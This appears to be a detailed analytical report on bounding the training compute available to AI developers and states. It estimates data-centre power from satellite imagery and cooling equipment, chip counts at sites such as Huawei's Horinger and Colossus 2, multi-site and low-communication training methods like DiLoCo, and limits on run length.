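Evidence of a site's grid power comes from utility statements and satellite images of substations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives the example of Colossus 1, the older Memphis site. In 2024 the local utility published an annotated satellite image that labeled one planned substation as 150 MW. Later images showed another substation of roughly the same size, which suggested a further 150 MW. In May 2025 the utility announced that the site was receiving 150 MW and would probably get another 150 MW that autumn.

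Counting only the substations would have given too low a bound, though. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1's IT power at 340 MW in June 2026, which exceeds the substations' 300 MW even before cooling is included. The site also gets power from gas turbines, which an analyst can count in an image by their round exhaust stacks. Air-quality permits often list how many turbines an owner may install.

The same permits usually cover diesel backup generators and list the capacity of each one. Owners often install enough generators to run the whole site, so their total capacity is another estimate of the site's power. Epoch AI warns that some sites have much less backup than they would need for this, and that this is increasingly common among the largest sites.

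What an analyst can see depends on the image's resolution. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, at 10 metres per pixel, show cleared land and new roofs. Telling a chiller from a generator requires a resolution of about 50 centimetres, and counting the fans on a chiller requires 30 centimetres or better. Analysts usually have to buy images that sharp.

Satellite images do not show the chips inside a site. In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that images are of limited use for tracking computing power because the number, type and power consumption of the chips are all hard to determine from them. The Federation of American Scientists responds in its report that images still support broad estimates of capacity and independent checks on construction. Heim and Pilz are right that images don't reliably reveal chip type, which has to come from other evidence.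 Methods for estimating power from images have improved a good deal since they wrote, mainly because of work on cooling equipment.

### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a site's cooling plant has to be able to remove at least that much. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. The analyst counts the units in an image and calculates:

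**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the plant also has to remove.

One test of the model used a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model predicted a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion, so the estimate was less than 1% off.

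However, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives each building at the site only 79 MW of IT power. If that is right, the building has more than twice the cooling its servers need, and even an exact figure for the cooling towers' capacity would overstate the servers' power. That figure would still be a valid upper bound, but a loose one.

The model's stated error depends on the test:

- Judging by manufacturers' specifications, a unit's true capacity could be up to twice or as little as half the prediction, depending on how the owner runs it.
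- In the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, the predictions were almost exact.
- Where it had some other reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value.
- Overall, it expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

Epoch AI tuned the model on some of the same reference data, so errors at new sites may be larger than the 77–118% range suggests. The factor of 1.4 is the better guide. If the model estimates 200 MW, the true figure is probably between 143 and 280 MW, though one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4.

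Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers. Relying on visible cooling can also make the bound too low. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside and the model doesn't cover them, so an analyst could leave one out even though it can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips.

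Epoch AI has six estimates, drawn from several kinds of evidence, of the facility power per building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. They range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy. That is a sensible best estimate, but someone calculating an upper bound should start from 190 MW.

### Huawei's Horinger site

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied the whole method to a site whose owner discloses little. Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the buildings in the North zone because their roofs have few cooling towers, so they probably don't hold powerful AI chips. That left four apparently complete buildings in the other two zones, with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

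They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, coloured "ghosts" around the fans indicate that they are turning. By this evidence, the first building was running by June 2025, the second by May 2026 and the third by August 2026. For the fourth, a local government notice reported a completion filing in September. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* adds three months for installing servers and estimates that the building will start running in late December.

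The racks are probably not all in use, so Epoch AI multiplies the cooling-based figure of 286 MW by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the wider Horinger development zone. This gives 216 MW, of which the three buildings now running account for 170 MW.

Cottier and Bye inferred each building's chips from what Huawei was selling about four months before that building opened. The first building would have received both the Ascend 910C and the older 910B, and the others only the 910C. This gives about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or roughly 1,500 watts of IT power per chip. A 910C counts as about 0.76 H100e, so the total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

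As a check, Cottier and Bye compare this with Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026. Horinger would account for about a ninth of those sales, which is plausible for one of the largest AI sites in China. But the check is weak, because even 300,000 chips at Horinger would fit comfortably within total sales.

The largest run follows from the core formula, with 100 days and 40% utilisation as assumptions:

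- 81,000 H100e × 989×10^12 FLOP/s gives 8.0×10^19 FLOP/s at 16 bits.
- At 40% utilisation, 3.2×10^19 FLOP/s of that is useful training arithmetic.
- One hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds.
- The product is about 2.8×10^26 FLOP.

The 90% interval for the chips gives a range of 1.2×10^26 to 4.8×10^26 FLOP. This range covers only hardware uncertainty, since the duration and utilisation stay fixed. Even its lower end is about twelve times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so an error in the chip count is unlikely to change the conclusion that Horinger could exceed it.

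These figures are best estimates. For an upper bound, suppose all four buildings are running with every rack full. At Horinger's ratio of about 2,100 watts per H100e, 286 MW supports 136,000 H100e. If the cooling model's estimate is also too low by a factor of 1.4, the total is about 191,000 H100e. The same 100-day run could then reach 6.5×10^26 FLOP, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would take just over five months. Filling the buildings would take about 250,000 910Cs, a little over a quarter of those sold by March, so Huawei's sales don't rule it out.

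None of this bounds Huawei's total compute. By Cottier and Bye's figures, most of the 910Cs sold went to places other than Horinger, and two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

### Why power alone gives a loose bound

As with OpenAI's fleet, the compute that a given amount of power supports depends on the chips. Epoch AI's entries for individual sites show how wide the differences are:

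| Site | IT power | H100e | Watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2,100 |
| Colossus 1 | 340 MW | 276,000 | 1,230 |
| Google Omaha, now | 237 MW | 199,000 | 1,190 |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 845 |
| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | 395 MW | 904,000 | 437 |

Horinger needs almost five times as much power per H100e as Google should need at Omaha in 2028. An analyst who knew only that Horinger had 170 MW, and assumed it used the same chips as Colossus 2, would conclude that it had about 200,000 H100e, two and a half times the best estimate.

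The amount of computing a given power supply can support depends heavily on when the building opens. Epoch AI assigns the same 79 MW to every building at Omaha. The first, which opened by April 2024, holds about 40,000 H100e. The third, which probably opened in June 2026, holds about 111,000. The fifth, expected in July 2028, would hold about 401,000, ten times as many as the first.

That last number is speculative. Google hadn't started constructing the fourth or fifth building by May 2026, and the fifth would need chips more than three times as efficient as those in the third. Pilz and colleagues found that the energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers had improved by a factor of 1.34 a year. At that rate, a building's compute would grow by a factor of about 3.5 between April 2024 and July 2028.

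Newer chips don't always need less power per H100e. Huawei's next building at Horinger, expected in early 2028, would add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI. That is about 3,600 watts per H100e, considerably more than in the buildings already running. The estimate assumes the building will use Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT. H100e measures only rated 8-bit speed, so the new chips may have advantages it doesn't reflect.

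An upper bound on compute based on power supply should assume the most efficient chip the actor could have obtained by the date in question. For an American company, that is usually the latest chip from Nvidia or Google. The choice is harder for a Chinese company, because Huawei chips are the natural assumption at a Huawei site, but other sites might use smuggled Blackwell chips, which could more than double the compute from the same power supply.

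### When chip counts and power counts are independent

An estimate of a site's chips can confirm an estimate of its power only if neither was derived from the other. Epoch AI derives most of the compute figures in its database from power, by estimating how much a site can draw and then calculating how many of the owner's likely chips that would run. It calculated Horinger's 113,000 chips from a power estimate based on the site's cooling equipment, so the chips' 170 MW demand is not evidence that the power estimate is correct. The sales data is not a fully independent check either, because Cottier and Bye used it to choose the chip types before using it to check the total.

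The evidence for Colossus 2 is stronger. SpaceX's filing lists three batches totaling at least 440,000 Blackwell chips and about 830 MW of server power, which Epoch AI converts to 946 MW of IT power. Images from June 2026 show enough cooling for roughly 850 MW, and the generating equipment could support about 900 MW. Both are within about 10% of the company's figure, and they would have been much lower if SpaceX had installed only half of what it claimed. The images don't show the type of chip, so the H100e total still depends on the filing.

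Evidence can also be circular across datasets. Epoch AI bases its estimate of the chips SpaceXAI owns on its analysis of the company's data centres, and its estimate for Amazon partly on its analysis of Amazon's data centres. When it uses ownership data to infer a site's chips, it avoids circularity by using only the independent parts of that data. Readers who compare the published totals need to take the same care. For example, the narrow range for SpaceXAI's fleet at the end of 2025 is derived from the Colossus figures, so it can't confirm them.

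The two estimates of OpenAI's fleet, from its disclosed power and from its rental bills, are largely independent. If the bills had implied twice as many chips as the power could run, one of the inputs would have been wrong.

### The largest sites

Colossus 2 is the largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's database. By late November 2026 it had 1,246 MW of IT power and about 1.48 million H100e, up from 946 MW and 1.11 million in the August entry. Cottier and Bye's comparison, in which Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's compute, uses the August figure. With the November figure, the share is 5.5%.

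At 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation, 1.48 million H100e could complete a training run of about 5×10^27 FLOP in 100 days. The run would need the entire site, which Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor share.

A ranking by power can differ from a ranking by compute. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, first with 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946 MW. But New Carlisle had about 818,000 H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter less than Colossus 2 at the time.

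Since August 2024, the record for compute at a single site has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year, doubling every seven months. Epoch AI fitted this trend to only ten past records, several of them set by the same sites, and when it varied the data to account for errors in its estimates, the results ranged from 2.3 to 5.1. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power has grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since mid-2024, doubling every ten months. The remaining growth in compute, a factor of about 1.4 a year, comes from chips that do more computing per watt. Growth may pause, since Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It projects that Meta's Hyperion site will reach 3.7 million H100e at the start of 2028.

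The whole database covers 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that these held 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Coverage has improved quickly, from about 15% across 13 sites in November 2025, but it is still too low to treat the sum of a company's listed sites as an upper bound. Some of the missing capacity is in smaller data centres, which are harder to find in images.

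### Announced, permitted and running power

Plans for new sites appear long before the power is available. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that SpaceX plans about 13 GW of data-centre capacity for 2027. They think this is possible and have identified sites for more than 9 GW. In early November, 3.6 GW was under construction.

Single announcements can be just as hard to use. On 29 November Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that a new grid connection would give Colossus 2 almost 1 GW more power. According to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), the utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, has not stated a capacity or a date, and its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW. At a PUE of 1.4 and Colossus 2's present efficiency, 1 GW would support about 845,000 more H100e, while 100 MW would support about 85,000. Some of the new power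 might also replace gas turbines that already supply the site.

Companies have commercial reasons to overstate their progress. In April 2025 Khazna, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its 100 MW site in Ajman were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the Federation of American Scientists report finds that the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna's target had also slipped, from opening the site by the third quarter of 2025 to completing an initial phase in December 2026.

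Forecasts by outsiders can be too early as well. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) used permits and construction progress to predict when five sites would pass 1 GW of facility power. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to pass 1 GW in February 2026, but in April the site had only 490 MW of IT power, or about 690 MW for the whole facility at a PUE of 1.4. It passed 1 GW by mid-June. Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus site to pass 1 GW in May, but the site had 676 MW of IT power in late November and would still be short of 1 GW at the same PUE.

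Orders for generating equipment are stronger evidence of a site's power capacity than an announcement, but weaker evidence than a running site. In 2025, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry, found that xAI accounted for 1,140 MW of orders at Solaris, a gas turbine supplier. Only about 460 MW of turbines were in operation or under construction at the time. Solaris expected to have more than 1.1 GW running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027.

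Epoch AI estimates that even a finished site uses only 60–80% of its power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. An upper bound on compute should still assume full capacity, since an owner determined to complete a large run could keep the chips busier than usual.

Permits tend to overstate running power because an owner may not have installed everything it is allowed to. Colossus 1 had permission for 15 permanent gas turbines from July 2025, and an image from that October shows 12. But the same site had 35 turbines in April 2025, when 15 were permitted according to the Federation of American Scientists report. At Southaven, Mississippi, where turbines supply Colossus 2, campaigners who sued xAI in April 2026 believed there were 33. The state regulator later confirmed 46, and Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May.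 An analyst who needs an upper bound should therefore count the turbines in a recent image, even when official figures are available.

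## Can all of an actor's chips work on one run?

SpaceX keeps most of its AI chips at its two Colossus sites in Memphis, while OpenAI rents chips at sites belonging to several cloud companies. Adding up the chips at all of an actor's sites gives a valid upper bound, but that bound may be far too high if the network can't connect distant sites for a single run.

The chips in a training run need a network because they have to combine their results at every step. In each step, they process a batch of data, often tens of millions of tokens, and calculate a gradient, which is a list of corrections with one number for every parameter. They use the combined gradient to update the model, and the next step starts from the updated parameters.

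### Links within a rack, across a building and between sites

Developers divide the work in several ways, and each needs a different amount of communication. Tensor parallelism splits each large multiplication among several chips, which must then combine their partial results at every layer. This usually requires the fast links within a rack. In Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, each chip can send 7.2 terabits per second (Tbps) to the others.

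Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a different set of the model's layers. A group passes only its output to the next group, so the network across a building can carry the traffic. Each chip in an NVL72 rack connects to the rest of the building at 400 gigabits per second (Gbps), one-eighteenth the speed of its links within the rack.

Data parallelism gives each group of chips a copy of the model and a different share of the batch. The groups exchange only gradients, once per step, so they can be in different buildings or cities. The speed between sites depends on how much fibre the owner installs. A design in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* has 6 petabits per second (Pbps) between neighbouring sites, or about 37 Gbps for each of the 160,000 chips at an average site. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024) adds a fourth method,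 expert parallelism, which spreads a model's specialised sub-networks over different chips.

Fast links can connect more chips than fit in one rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses optical links to join 384 Ascend 910C chips. At 0.76 H100e per chip, the system provides about 290 H100e, compared with about 180 for an NVL72, even though each Ascend chip has less than a third of a Blackwell chip's speed. It also needs much more power, roughly 580 kilowatts compared with 150 for the NVL72, at the per-chip rates given earlier for Horinger and the GB200. But Huawei's design shows that a good network can partly make up for weak chips, so an analyst shouldn't rule out a large run just because each chip is slow.

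### The data exchanged in one step

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, gives an idea of the amounts involved. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), its developers used 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which comes to about 235,000 steps. Suppose an actor wants to repeat the run in 90 days with its chips divided between two sites:

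1. Dividing 90 days by 235,000 steps gives 33 seconds per step.
2. The gradient has 671 billion numbers. At 16 bits each, every site has to send 10.7 trillion bits to the other in each step.
3. If the exchange is to lengthen the run by no more than 5%, it has to finish in 1.65 seconds, which takes a link of 6.5 Tbps in each direction.

That is a modest requirement for a data centre, since the external ports of one NVL72 rack can carry 28.8 Tbps, more than four times as much. If the sites could send the whole gradient while the chips were still computing, 0.33 Tbps would be enough. A single exchange would take two days over a home internet connection that uploads at 60 megabits per second (Mbps).

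Larger clusters need faster links. With ten times as many chips and the same batch, a step takes 3.3 seconds and the required speed rises to 65 Tbps. Some companies already have links that fast. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* quotes a Microsoft executive who said at the company's 2025 developer conference that its network between AI data centres supports up to 400 Tbps.

### A ten-gigawatt run at 23 sites

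Epoch AI applied similar reasoning to a training run of 5×10^28 FLOP, about 100 times the compute of xAI's Grok 4. It chose 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. The design puts a data centre near each plant and joins the sites in a ring with 4,800 km of fibre. With 10 GW in total, the sites could power about 51,000 NVL72 racks, or 3.7 million chips, and complete the run in about 100 days at 30% utilisation.

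The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token. Epoch AI assumes batches of 1.1 billion tokens, which gives 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each. It allows a quarter of a second per step for exchanging gradients. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km of fibre, and sending the gradient over a 6 Pbps link takes about 190 milliseconds, so the exchange just fits. In the worst case, with no overlap between computing and communication, the run would take five days longer than at a single site.

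The network would cost about $410 million: $290 million for fibre and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to construct the data centres, which would also need $150 billion of racks. Epoch AI concludes that such a run is technically feasible but that companies will prefer large single campuses as long as they can get enough power for them. Spreading a run across sites adds points of failure, makes the software more complex, and requires permits from many authorities.

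The least certain input is the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from much smaller experiments. If the largest useful batch were only a quarter as big, each step would take 1.2 seconds and the same network would lengthen the run by up to 18%, so the actor would complete about 15% less compute in a given time. That error is small compared with the uncertainty in most chip counts, so distance alone is a poor reason to leave out a site with dedicated fibre.

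### Runs across several buildings and sites

Google trained its first Gemini models across several sites in 2023. Lockwood describes how it grouped its TPUs into "superpods" of 4,096 chips, put one copy of the model in each, and used data parallelism between them. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* also describes Gemini 1 Ultra as a run across several data centres. The number of sites and the distances between them are unclear, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

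OpenAI later confirmed that it used more than one cluster to train GPT-4.5. A paper it co-wrote on power fluctuations mentions training jobs that occupy most of a data centre, or several data centres on the same electricity grid.

Meta trained Llama 4 on a cluster of about 100,000 chips in five buildings, with up to 3 km of fibre between chips, according to ZenML's *Scaling AI Network Infrastructure for Large Language Model Training*. Lockwood (2026), in *Meta's GB200 cluster*, describes a newer Meta system with 83,000 chips, also in five buildings. An analyst who assumed that a run had to fit in one of the newer system's buildings would have counted only about 17,000 chips.

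The next step is to join whole data centres. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a one-gigawatt cluster spanning several buildings in one region, with a network layer that can also connect different regions. Techstrong IT gives the capacity of these connections as 16–48 Pbps per pair, several times the 6 Pbps in Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told Transformer that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres. Such contracts help set a bound because they indicate which of a company's sites could take part in a single run.

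In the longest-distance test with a published speed comparison, NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 chips divided between two data centres about 1,000 km apart. The run kept more than 96% of the speed NVIDIA had measured in a single data centre. This shows that distance itself slows training only slightly, but a cluster of 100,000 chips would need a much faster link to get the same result.

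Epoch AI calls any training across distant sites "decentralised", while *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls it "distributed" when one organisation coordinates the sites.

### Training with less frequent exchanges

An actor without fast fibre can instead exchange data less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It works in rounds:

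1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it separately for a fixed number of steps, on different data.
2. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved since the round began.
3. The sites average these changes, and a second optimisation program uses the average to update the shared model.
4. All sites replace their copies with the updated model and begin the next round.

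Epoch AI reports that the method lost only a little quality with up to 500 steps per round, which reduces the data sent by up to a factor of 500. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, exchanging data every 100 steps would mean sending 10.7 trillion bits every 55 minutes, an average of only 3.2 Gbps. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, spreads out the traffic by sending one part of the model at a time.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of about this speed (2–5 Gbps). The run finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronisation. Models trained with the new method averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 Gbps of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gbps for ordinary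 data parallelism.

Decoupled DiLoCo also lets sites train without waiting for each other. A central program merges updates from whichever sites have sent them, giving more weight to sites that have processed more data, so an actor can combine chips of different speeds. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, trained a small model on two generations of Google's TPUs, with the slowest groups 18% behind the fastest. The result was about as good as when all the groups waited for each other, and no computing time was lost to waiting. Older chips may therefore belong in the total for a capacity bound, even if the actor would normally keep them out of its largest runs.

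Breaking a run into separate groups also limits the damage when hardware fails. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. In simulations by Douillard and colleagues, conventional training on such a cluster spent 58% of its time on useful work, even when it could continue without the failed chips. Dividing the cluster into eight groups raised this to 88%. At that scale, a loosely connected run could get more out of the same chips than a tightly connected one. However, only the failures were simulated at this scale, and the actual training experiments used thousands of chips and models of up to 9 billion parameters.

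### How much efficiency is lost

Infrequent communication can make a run less efficient. Chips may perform fewer FLOP because they stand idle during exchanges, or each FLOP may improve the model less than it would in an ordinary run.

In 2025 experiments on DiLoCo cited by Epoch AI, going from one group of chips to eight reduced quality as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. By a simple extrapolation, matching the quality of a centralised run would take about 1.8 times as much compute with 23 sites and about six times as much with 10,000 groups.

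Douillard and colleagues found no clear loss with eight groups, but they compared benchmark scores, which may be too coarse to reveal a 1.5-fold difference in compute. They also found that the method compares better with conventional training as models get larger. The extrapolated figures may therefore be too pessimistic for frontier models, though nobody has published a test at that size.

This loss doesn't lower a capacity bound, which counts FLOP regardless of how much they improve the model. A regulator checking compliance with a FLOP threshold should therefore ignore it, but an official estimating how capable a model could be might reasonably reduce the figure.

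The largest runs over the ordinary internet give some idea of how much time goes into communication:

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 | 82% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 | 94.5% |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7×10^20 | 82% |

Covenant-72B used the most compute of the three. Volunteers, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, trained separately for 20 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates in about 70 seconds (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). They kept the exchange short by sending only the largest changes, at very low precision, which cut the data by a factor of 146. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, an older model trained on almost twice as many tokens,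 scored slightly lower, at 65.6%.

Orion-100B had more parameters but trained for only two days. According to Cruz in *Orion-100B*, its developers used pipeline parallelism to split the model among single chips in five American data centres, so no participant needed enough memory for the whole model. During the computing phases, the chips ran at about 65% of the speed they would have reached side by side, and exchanges took up another 18% of the total time. 0G's *DiLoCoX 107B decentralized AI training* presents a training framework for a slightly larger model rather than a finished model.

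Covenant-72B used roughly a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4, so training over the internet is still far from the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the compute of the largest internet runs has grown by a factor of about 20 a year, compared with five for frontier models, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. It doubts that volunteer networks can gather enough chips to catch up within the decade. But a network with the peak speed of Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, could perform a run of about 2×10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold, in 100 days without a large data centre that satellites could detect.

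These results are a problem for Scher and Thiergart's proposal to limit runs by giving groups of 128 chips only slow external links. On average, about 17 groups contributed to each round of Covenant-72B. Lidin and colleagues calculated the exchange time for upload speeds of at most 110 Mbps per group. The run still used slightly more compute than one isolated group of 128 H100s could provide in 90 days. Such a rule would need much slower links than its designers might expect, or inspectors who could check what the groups send each other.

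Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute across distant chips than pretraining. Most of the work is generating attempts at tasks, which those chips can do using a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. In INTELLECT-2, a run with more than 800 participating machines, the chips generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model, according to Epoch AI. Since the bounds here include reinforcement learning, chips with poor connections can contribute to the total even if they are useless for pretraining.

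### Limits from batch size and latency

Faster links can't make a run arbitrarily large, because training steps have to happen one after another. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but extra tokens add very little beyond a point called the critical batch size. An actor with more chips then has to shorten each step. But a step has a minimum length, since data must pass through the model's layers in order and the results must cross the network before the next step can start.

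Each training step in the ten-gigawatt design uses about 2.6×10^22 FLOP. If no step could take less than a quarter of a second, a 100-day run could fit at most 35 million steps, or about 9×10^29 FLOP, however many chips the actor had. A larger model or a larger useful batch would raise this limit.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated in 2024 that this "latency wall" lies between 3×10^30 and 10^32 FLOP, for runs of two to nine months. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts it at 2×10^31 FLOP, but predicts that the time spent moving data will become a serious problem above about 2×10^28 FLOP.

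The latency wall doesn't affect any bound today. At 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation, the 49 million H100e projected to exist worldwide at the end of 2026 could perform about 1.7×10^29 FLOP in 100 days, less than a tenth of the lowest estimate for the wall.

The figure of 2×10^28 FLOP is closer to what existing fleets can reach. Google's running chips at the end of 2025 could have reached 1.2×10^28 FLOP in 100 days, and its fleet has grown since. But 2×10^28 is not a hard limit, because larger batches give the chips more work between data exchanges. Epoch AI's own ten-gigawatt study describes a run of 5×10^28 FLOP as feasible. An analyst calculating an upper bound for the largest companies should therefore not cap it at 2×10^28 FLOP.

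### Building, region or whole chip stock

Developers have trained across several buildings since at least 2023, so an upper bound based on a single building is almost never appropriate. To justify treating each building separately, an analyst would need direct evidence, such as from an inspection, that the links between buildings are too slow for a shared run.

A best estimate of the largest pretraining run a company would normally attempt should usually count the chips in one region. Most of the large clusters with known layouts consist of neighbouring buildings, and Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large campuses. An upper bound should include the actor's whole chip stock, because dedicated fibre to link its sites costs little compared with the chips, and an actor that can't install it could use a method like DiLoCo.

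How much this choice matters depends on how concentrated the chips are. The table assumes 100 days at 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation:

| Actor | One large site | Whole stock | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, November 2026 | 5.0×10^27 FLOP (Colossus 2) | 6.0×10^27 FLOP (both Colossus sites) | 1.2 times |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.7×10^27 FLOP (Fairwater Atlanta) | 5.9×10^27 FLOP | 3.5 times |
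| China as a whole | 2.8×10^26 FLOP (Horinger) | 5×10^27 to 10^28 FLOP | 18–35 times |

The OpenAI row assumes that the company could have used all of Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, the largest data centre at the time. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that this one site could perform about 70 GPT-4-scale runs in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took to train. OpenAI's whole fleet could have done about 240.

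The difference is largest for a state that might pool the chips of many companies. China's figure combines Horinger's capacity in 2026 with a national total from the end of 2025, so the true ratio is probably higher. A national run would have to join Huawei chips, legally imported Nvidia chips and smuggled ones, in clusters with different owners and software. Google's experiments with mixed hardware covered only its own TPUs, so nobody has publicly shown that such a combination works at scale. Chinese companies would also have to stop most of their other work for months. These obstacles make a run on the whole national stock unlikely but not impossible, and an analyst who used Horinger alone as China's upper bound could set it too low by a factor of more than 30.

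## How long can a run last, and how fast do its chips really work?

The bounds so far have mostly assumed a run of about 100 days at 40% utilisation, and a determined actor could exceed both.

### How long large runs take

Epoch AI examined 38 language models released after 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out. Their training times grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. The training runs for Llama 3 and other large models of its time took up to 90 days, so if the trend continues, the largest runs of late 2026 would last roughly seven months.

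Some recent runs by smaller developers were much shorter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, reports 21.9 days of pretraining and about four weeks of reinforcement learning. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that the Chinese company Meituan's LongCat-2.0 model took about 33 days on 50,000 Chinese chips. Neither run is large enough to count against Epoch AI's trend, but they show that a developer with plenty of chips can choose to finish quickly.

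### Why companies avoid very long runs

Chips and training methods keep improving, so a developer that starts later may overtake one that started early. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a formula. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline. If it waits, each dollar buys more speed, but the chips have less time to run:

**Compute by the deadline = budget × speed per dollar at the start × time left**

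If speed per dollar grows at a continuous rate of *g* a year, this product is largest when the run lasts 1/*g* years. Sevilla and colleagues put *g* at 0.281 for hardware, which gives 3.6 years. Anything else that improves while the developer waits shortens the best run:

| What improves during the wait | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and methods | 1.2 years |
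| Hardware and budgets | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, methods and budgets | 6.5 months |
| The same, but the developer adds new chips during the run | 10.2 months |

Using newer estimates of progress in hardware and methods, Epoch AI estimates the limit on run length at 8.6 months, with a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend, frontier runs would reach 8.6 months around May 2027.

Developers don't seem to plan this way, though. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tested the model on 95 past runs and found that the average run used chips 2.5 years out of date, which roughly halved its speed per dollar. The formula also doesn't account for a company's ability to keep using its chips after the run ends. Still, the longest run in the data lasted six months, which is consistent with every limit in the table. An Epoch AI researcher replied that developers mostly weigh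 the gains from further training against the disadvantages of a late release, but that about a year should remain a rough practical limit.

### An actor that can afford to wait

A government trying to reach a given number of FLOP has no reason to wait for better training methods, because they improve the model without adding FLOP. It also has no reason to wait for a bigger budget if it can add chips during the run. Hardware progress is then the only reason to wait, and it limits the run to 3.6 years, or 3.3 with Epoch AI's newer figure. If export controls keep an actor from getting better chips, waiting gains it nothing and this argument puts no limit on the length of the run.

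A longer run can make up for a small chip stock. Cunningham estimates that a run the size of Kimi K3's pretraining, about 2.4×10^25 FLOP, would need 81,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips to finish in 30 days, or 27,000 to finish in 90 days. At the same efficiency, about 6,700 chips could finish it in a year.

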